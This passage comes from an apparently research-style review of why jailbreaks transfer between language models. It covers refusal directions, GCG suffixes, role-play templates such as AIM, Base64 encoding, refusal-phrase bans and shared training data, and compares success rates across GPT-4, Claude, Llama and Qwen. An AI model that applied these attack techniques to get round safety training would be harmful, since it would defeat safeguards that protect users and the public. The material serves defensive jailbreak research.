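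### How one mechanism and many can both be right

Ball's team and Kirch's team asked different questions, which can have different answers. Ball's team asked whether successful jailbreaks have something in common that researchers can reverse. Kirch's team asked whether the features that separate successful from failed attempts with some jailbreak methods also do so with another method.

Jailbreaks can appear to share a mechanism even if they suppress refusal for different reasons. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 5 on the refusal direction, and a plain harmful request scores 10. A role-play prompt and a translated request each lower the score to 3, and adding 7 restores refusal in both cases. The size of the drop may still depend on the story in the role-play prompt, and on how much of the language appeared in safety training for the translated request. A probe that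 had learned to recognise persuasive stories would then not help detect translated requests.

A probe could in principle learn to read the refusal score itself, which would work for both. Even such a probe wouldn't fully predict success, because the judge in Kirch and colleagues' study counted vague or incoherent answers as failures.

The evidence is consistent with jailbreaks taking many routes to a few shared controls over refusal. How they act on those controls may also vary somewhat, since GCG and GPTFuzz affected different attention heads in Llama 2. Whether this counts as one mechanism or many depends partly on whether "mechanism" means the routes or the controls.

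### From many jailbreaks to many models

Even if many jailbreaks work through the same mechanism in one model, they may not work on other models. For example, Llama and Qwen could each have a single refusal direction, with role play lowering the score on that direction only in Llama and ciphers lowering it only in Qwen. None of these jailbreaks would then transfer between the two models. The same text could also break both models by affecting different features in each.

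Ball and colleagues' results weakly support the second possibility. The AIM template worked 68% of the time on MPT and at least 93% of the time on the other three models, yet jailbreaks generally reduced the harmfulness measure much less on MPT. The size of that contrast depends partly on where in the prompt the researchers took the measurement, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Two other studies examine what changes inside models when attacks move from one to another. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) generated attacks on Llama 2 7B, replayed them on Llama 2 13B, and compared the two models. They prompted each model to name the intent of a request, then deleted words one at a time. They considered a word more important the more its deletion changed the model's prediction.

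In the researchers' main example, the two most revealing words of a request about explosives accounted for 58% of the total importance on the source model. After they added a GCG string, the string accounted for 63% and the two words for about 15%. On the target model, the same string accounted for only 35% and the two words for about 26%, and the model refused. The text that PAIR added accounted for 67% on the source model and 43% on the target.

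Lin and colleagues think the attacks had become too closely fitted to the source model. When they swapped the two halves of the GCG string and retried it on that model, the string's share of importance fell to 40% and the model went back to refusing. A persona or pretext that a person wrote without repeatedly testing it on one model may be less fragile. Across the full test set, importance shifted less between the two models for PAIR than for GCG, even though PAIR adds more text in the example. PAIR's prompts are readable, but they aren't human-written either.

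*From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (2026) cites Lin and colleagues' work as evidence that a jailbreak's success depends on the internal properties of individual models. But a comparison of two sizes of Llama 2 is limited support for such a general claim, and the claim may not apply to human-written jailbreaks.

The suffix study from October 2025, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, connects transfer directly to the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used GCG to generate 10,000 strings on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They measured how far each string moved a request away from refusal:

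push = (v · representation without the string) − (v · representation with it)

where v is the refusal direction. They also measured how far the string moved the representation in all other directions.

Most of the analysis is about whether a string made for one request also works for another on the same model. A stronger push was associated with more success on all four models. When the push was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of success were about 3 times as high on Llama 3.2 1B and about 37 times as high on Llama 2 7B, with the other measured factors at their averages.

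The researchers tested transfer only between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. For strings made on Llama and tried on Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. They found no significant relationship for strings made on Qwen and tried on Llama, probably because so few of them worked. Strings made on Llama, which was harder to break, also transferred better than strings made on Qwen. Attacks on robust models likewise transferred better in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

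Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested whether the push causes success by altering GCG to favour strings with a larger push on Llama 3.2. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below the original rate when they gave the push too much weight. This supports a causal role, though the effect was small and the test involved only one model.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Follows attacks from one model to another? |
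|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B | Mostly readable templates | No |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and 13B | Mostly automated methods | No |
| Kirch and colleagues | Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 35 mixed methods | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B | GCG and PAIR | Yes, within one family |
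| Ball, Hasrati and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B | GCG | Yes, between two companies |

Angell and colleagues measured similarity using only harmless prompts, so their measure doesn't show what the jailbreaks changed either. None of these studies shows that a human-written jailbreak works through the same internal change in different companies' models.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) proposes studying what happens inside models when poems and stories jailbreak them. Because such prompts work on many models, it hypothesizes that the models share internal properties. One test would be to give several companies' open-weight models the same human-written prompts, including ones that fail, and measure how much each prompt lowers each model's refusal score. If the prompts that lower it most in Llama also lower it most in Qwen and Gemma, after controlling for how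 harmful each request is, the models probably share a weakness. Restoring the score in each model would show whether the drop caused the jailbreak to succeed.

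## Shared data and shared safety methods as causes

If models from different companies share a weakness, it probably comes from something the companies have in common. They may train on much of the same web text, use the same safety datasets, follow similar procedures, or train on the answers of one another's models. These causes are hard to tell apart because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their training data.

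### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work, which is that safety training fails in two ways.

They called one of these "competing objectives". A chatbot has learned to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these goals conflict. For example, an attacker can ban the usual phrases of refusal, or tell the model to begin with enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this harmless-looking instruction, and because ordinary text rarely turns from enthusiastic agreement to refusal, it then tends to answer the harmful request.

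They called the other "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned from web pages to understand requests written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without ever being trained to refuse one.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were both new in spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. These are some of the results:

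| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| AIM (role play) | 75% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" (role play) | 53% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening words | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Request placed among many unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Opening words, banned phrases and Base64 together | 56% | 66% |
| Strongest combination | 94% | 81% |

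Two controls support the idea of competing objectives. When the prescribed opening was only a greeting, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When the rules encouraged apologies instead of banning them, success fell from 25% to zero. The attacks therefore seem to work because their instructions conflict with refusal, rather than because they add instructions.

But Wei and colleagues couldn't see how either company had trained its model, and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two ideas a prominent hypothesis and said researchers didn't understand well enough why safeguards fail.

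### Which jailbreaks should transfer

If competing objectives are the cause, jailbreaks that use role play, pretexts or prescribed formats should work on any model trained to be both helpful and safe, which includes nearly every commercial chatbot.

Jailbreaks that exploit mismatched generalisation should transfer to fewer models. A cipher should work on a second model only if that model can read it and its safety training didn't cover it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave an unclear response to 91% of the Base64 requests and a harmful answer to only 3%, apparently because it couldn't decode them.

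The results for GPT-4 and Claude don't fit these predictions neatly. Role play should have transferred best, but it failed completely on Claude, while Base64 worked about equally well on both models. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role play. Claude even refused a harmless request inside these templates, so it had probably learned to react to the role play itself. By contrast, persona jailbreaks transferred much better than ciphers on the 20 open-weight models that Angell and colleagues tested. A jailbreak based on competing objectives may therefore transfer widely until a company trains against that technique.

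Wei and colleagues tried a set of attacks on both GPT-4 and Claude. Eight of them worked at least half the time on GPT-4. Of those eight, three worked at least 66% of the time on Claude, and the other five worked at most 9% of the time. All three combined an instruction to begin the reply with set words, a ban on certain phrases, and Base64 encoding.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the success of such combinations as support for mismatched generalisation. A model may have learned to resist each technique alone without being trained on them together. That is plausible, but a combination also puts more pressure on the model to comply, so either explanation could account for its success.

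### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have better data on ordinary mistakes than on jailbreaks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It included only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

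| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Coming from the same company raised models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as the models' design. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

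*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a more extreme version of the same pattern. All 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the models had been trained on completely different text. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts. Where the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will also tend to agree on the right answer, and the study will count this as a shared mistake.

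Kim and colleagues tested models' knowledge, not whether they refuse requests. Their results make it more plausible that rival companies' models also fail in similar ways against jailbreaks, but don't show which part of training is responsible.

### Overlapping pretraining text

The best experimental support for the idea that shared data causes shared weaknesses comes from image recognition. Adversarial examples are pictures with misleading changes too small for a person to notice, and they often fool more than one classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation for why this happens.

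Suppose a classifier must sort pictures into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is a number that the classifier calculates from a picture x. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is also robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

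A classifier trained only for accuracy will learn any useful feature, robust or not. If the data contains useful but fragile features, two classifiers trained on similar data will probably both learn them, and a change to the input that exploits them will fool both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering pictures slightly so that an existing classifier mistook them for another class, then labelling each picture with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so every label would look wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still identified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly in a test with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

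The researchers then trained five other network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. This is good evidence that adversarial examples transfer because classifiers learn the same fragile features.

By analogy, language models from every company may learn the same habits from similar text, such as staying in character or continuing in the style of a passage. These habits help a model predict text, but an attacker can exploit them. Unlike the small changes in an adversarial image, though, a human-written jailbreak is noticeable, and it gets a model to use an ability rather than make an error. Even for images, shared data may not be enough for attacks to transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between models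 trained with different kinds of learning.

### An experiment that varied the pretraining data

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how pretraining data affects jailbreaks. The researchers started with 75 small open models, each with 1 billion parameters, that another group had pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three separate runs per collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

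Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers calculated how often the model didn't refuse, and then correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly across the prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for each prompt, so the researchers corrected for the noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

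Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ show how consistent each model's results are with themselves.

They also measured how often a prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another, which is close to a transfer rate. They called a prompt reliable on a model if at least 90% of the model's answers weren't refusals.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
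|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Between models from different training runs, changing the pretraining data had little further effect on whether jailbreaks transferred. The study's other figures imply that about 22% of prompts were reliable on a typical model, so a prompt that was reliable on one model was about 2.7 times as likely as an average prompt to be reliable on a model trained on different data.

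This doesn't rule out overlapping text as a cause. The 25 collections are mostly web text, and some are mixtures or filtered versions of the same sources, so even models trained on different collections were probably trained on many of the same pages. The collection that stood out most kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated as most educational. Models trained on it had an average correlation of only 0.647 with models trained on the other collections. This suggests that data matters more when it differs more, though it is only one case.

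The models also agreed partly because they all tended to refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest templates. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each harmful request from the results for the 1,212 human-written jailbreaks in the set. The correlation was then 0.946 within a pretraining run, 0.421 between runs on the same data, and 0.365 between runs on different data. Much of the agreement between unrelated models therefore reflected a general ranking of attacks and requests from weak to strong, rather than particular weaknesses they shared.

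The automated judge often misclassified refusals as compliance. It measured an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a comparison with human labels. The researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and again found that models from the same run agreed more than models from different runs. It is unknown whether this pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

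The pretraining data of different models may include thousands of the same published jailbreaks, some with compliant answers attached. Models could have learned from these either to recognise jailbreaks or to comply with them. There seems to be no experiment that adds jailbreaks to pretraining data and measures the result. Some safety training data certainly includes published jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues had to remove test prompts that also appeared in their models' safety training data, which included jailbreaks collected from the internet. Models whose safety training data includes the same old jailbreaks should all resist them.

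### Shared safety datasets

Developers of open models often document their safety data. The models in Chang and colleagues' main experiment learned to refuse from Tülu 3, a public training mixture in which 110,800 of 866,138 examples are about safety. Other public collections include BeaverTails, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety data, and HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. We don't know how much the leading closed models rely on these collections or on similar private data.

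To test the effect of safety data, Chang and colleagues took some of the same pretrained models, replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other public collections, and kept the rest of the training unchanged. This is the closest study so far to an experiment that changes safety training and measures transfer before and after.

| Pair of models | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench |
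|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining runs, same safety data | 0.811 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same pretraining run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |

When both the pretraining run and the safety data differed, the correlation over all jailbreaks was 0.470. Sharing safety data therefore made two models' weaknesses much more alike, and over the full set it mattered more than sharing a pretraining run.

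However, almost all of the drop came from WildJailbreak. Tülu 3's safety data includes examples from the same WildJailbreak collection, so the original models had been trained on very similar prompts and the retrained models had not. On the human-written jailbreaks, the results for two models from the same run still agreed closely despite their different safety data.

Shared safety data may therefore mainly affect how models respond to attacks that resemble it. If two companies train on the same examples, their models will probably resist the same familiar jailbreaks. Whether they also share weaknesses to unfamiliar ones may depend more on other parts of their training. This evidence comes from three pretraining runs and one replacement dataset, so it is far from conclusive.

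### Similar training procedures

Companies could also produce similar weaknesses by using similar methods on different data. Wei and colleagues point to the objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, the training maximises

reward − β × (change from the original model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The reward is higher for answers that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The other two terms, weighted by β and γ, keep the model from losing its general abilities. They therefore penalise a refusal that is very unlikely as a continuation of ordinary text, even during safety training. Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model won't remove this conflict, because it is part of the training objective.

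Any company that uses a similar objective should face the same problem. This is a stronger reason to expect jailbreak techniques to transfer than to expect exact prompts to. Wei and colleagues say that the same principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, though particular prompts needed changes.

Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that a shared procedure doesn't determine which texts work. They pretrained one model twice more with the same data, in the same order and from the same starting numbers, so the runs differed only in tiny variations in how the hardware and software carried out the calculations. After safety training, the three versions still had a correlation of only 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. When two models came from separate runs on the same data, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both only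 27% of the time.

If a single developer can't reproduce the same weaknesses by repeating its own procedure, similar procedures at two companies are unlikely to explain why the exact same prompt works best on both companies' models. Similar procedures could still explain why role play or a false pretext works to some extent on many models.

A separate experiment shows how ordinary training can weaken refusal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of one model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then trained them all identically. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. These two copies refused harmful requests about equally often after they were trained to follow instructions.

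The researchers then trained the copies on general preferences between answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety text. Refusal also fell when they instead rewarded the models for finding greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety.

Most companies train their models for helpfulness or reasoning after teaching them to refuse, or do both together, so this could be a common source of weakness. But the difference between the two copies shows that the same procedure can damage one model more than another. That difference nearly disappeared when the final text was a very small part of pretraining, as 500 million tokens would be for a large commercial model. Lu and colleagues also tested plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. A proper test of this cause would change the training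 procedure while keeping all the data the same, and no experiment described here does that.

### Training on other companies' outputs

A company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model may copy that model's responses to jailbreaks as well as its abilities. If so, jailbreaks should transfer unusually well between the two models. The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues supports this for small open models, although its clearest evidence comes from optimised strings.

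Some links between models' training are public, such as Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations. For closed models, outsiders usually have to guess. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The models might have been built from the same earlier model, one might have learned from the other, or the leaderboard's data might have contained a mistake. Their agreement on wrong answers isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

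Jailbreaks can sometimes reveal a model's origins too. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pattern of prompts that broke a model identified its pretraining run among all 75 every time. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. After a change of safety data, the full set of prompts still identified all 12 models they tried, but by small margins, and 50 prompts succeeded only 14% of the time. The method might help expose a company that has quietly adapted another company's model, but it might not detect distillation, because a student model has its own pretraining run.

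### Why some models resist what breaks others

Robustness varied widely among models of similar ability, both on FAR.AI's leaderboard and in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Shared causes therefore can't be the only explanation for how easy a model is to jailbreak. Filters can explain some of the gap on the leaderboard, but the Arena's organisers had asked providers to turn theirs off.

Safety training alone can make a large difference to how often models refuse jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in their main comparison, the average rate of non-refusal on jailbreaks fell from 49% to 25%, according to their judge, although they had expected it to rise. The pretrained models were the same in both cases, so the different safety examples offset many of whatever weaknesses the models had acquired from web text.

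Differences in robustness don't disprove shared causes, though. Suppose 100 jailbreaks have the same order of strength against two companies' models, but the strongest 40 work against the weaker model and only the strongest 5 work against the other. Then 12.5% of the jailbreaks that break the weaker model will transfer to the stronger one, while all of those that break the stronger model will transfer to the weaker one. In one sense the models would share all their weaknesses, and the stronger model's company would only have raised the strength a jailbreak needs to succeed. This would also produce the asymmetry between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen in the Arena.

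But the order of jailbreaks by effectiveness differs between real models. AIM worked far better than Base64 on GPT-4 but never worked on Claude v1.3, where Base64 worked more than a third of the time. Even between Chang and colleagues' small models, which had the same data and safety training, a template that was 10 to 20 percentage points more effective than another on one model was less effective on a second model about a quarter of the time.

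Training a model against one jailbreak technique may also leave it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all the role play that Wei and colleagues tried, but for each of their 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they counted still worked. An attacker who could try all 28 would also have succeeded on every request with GPT-4, though often with a different jailbreak than on Claude.
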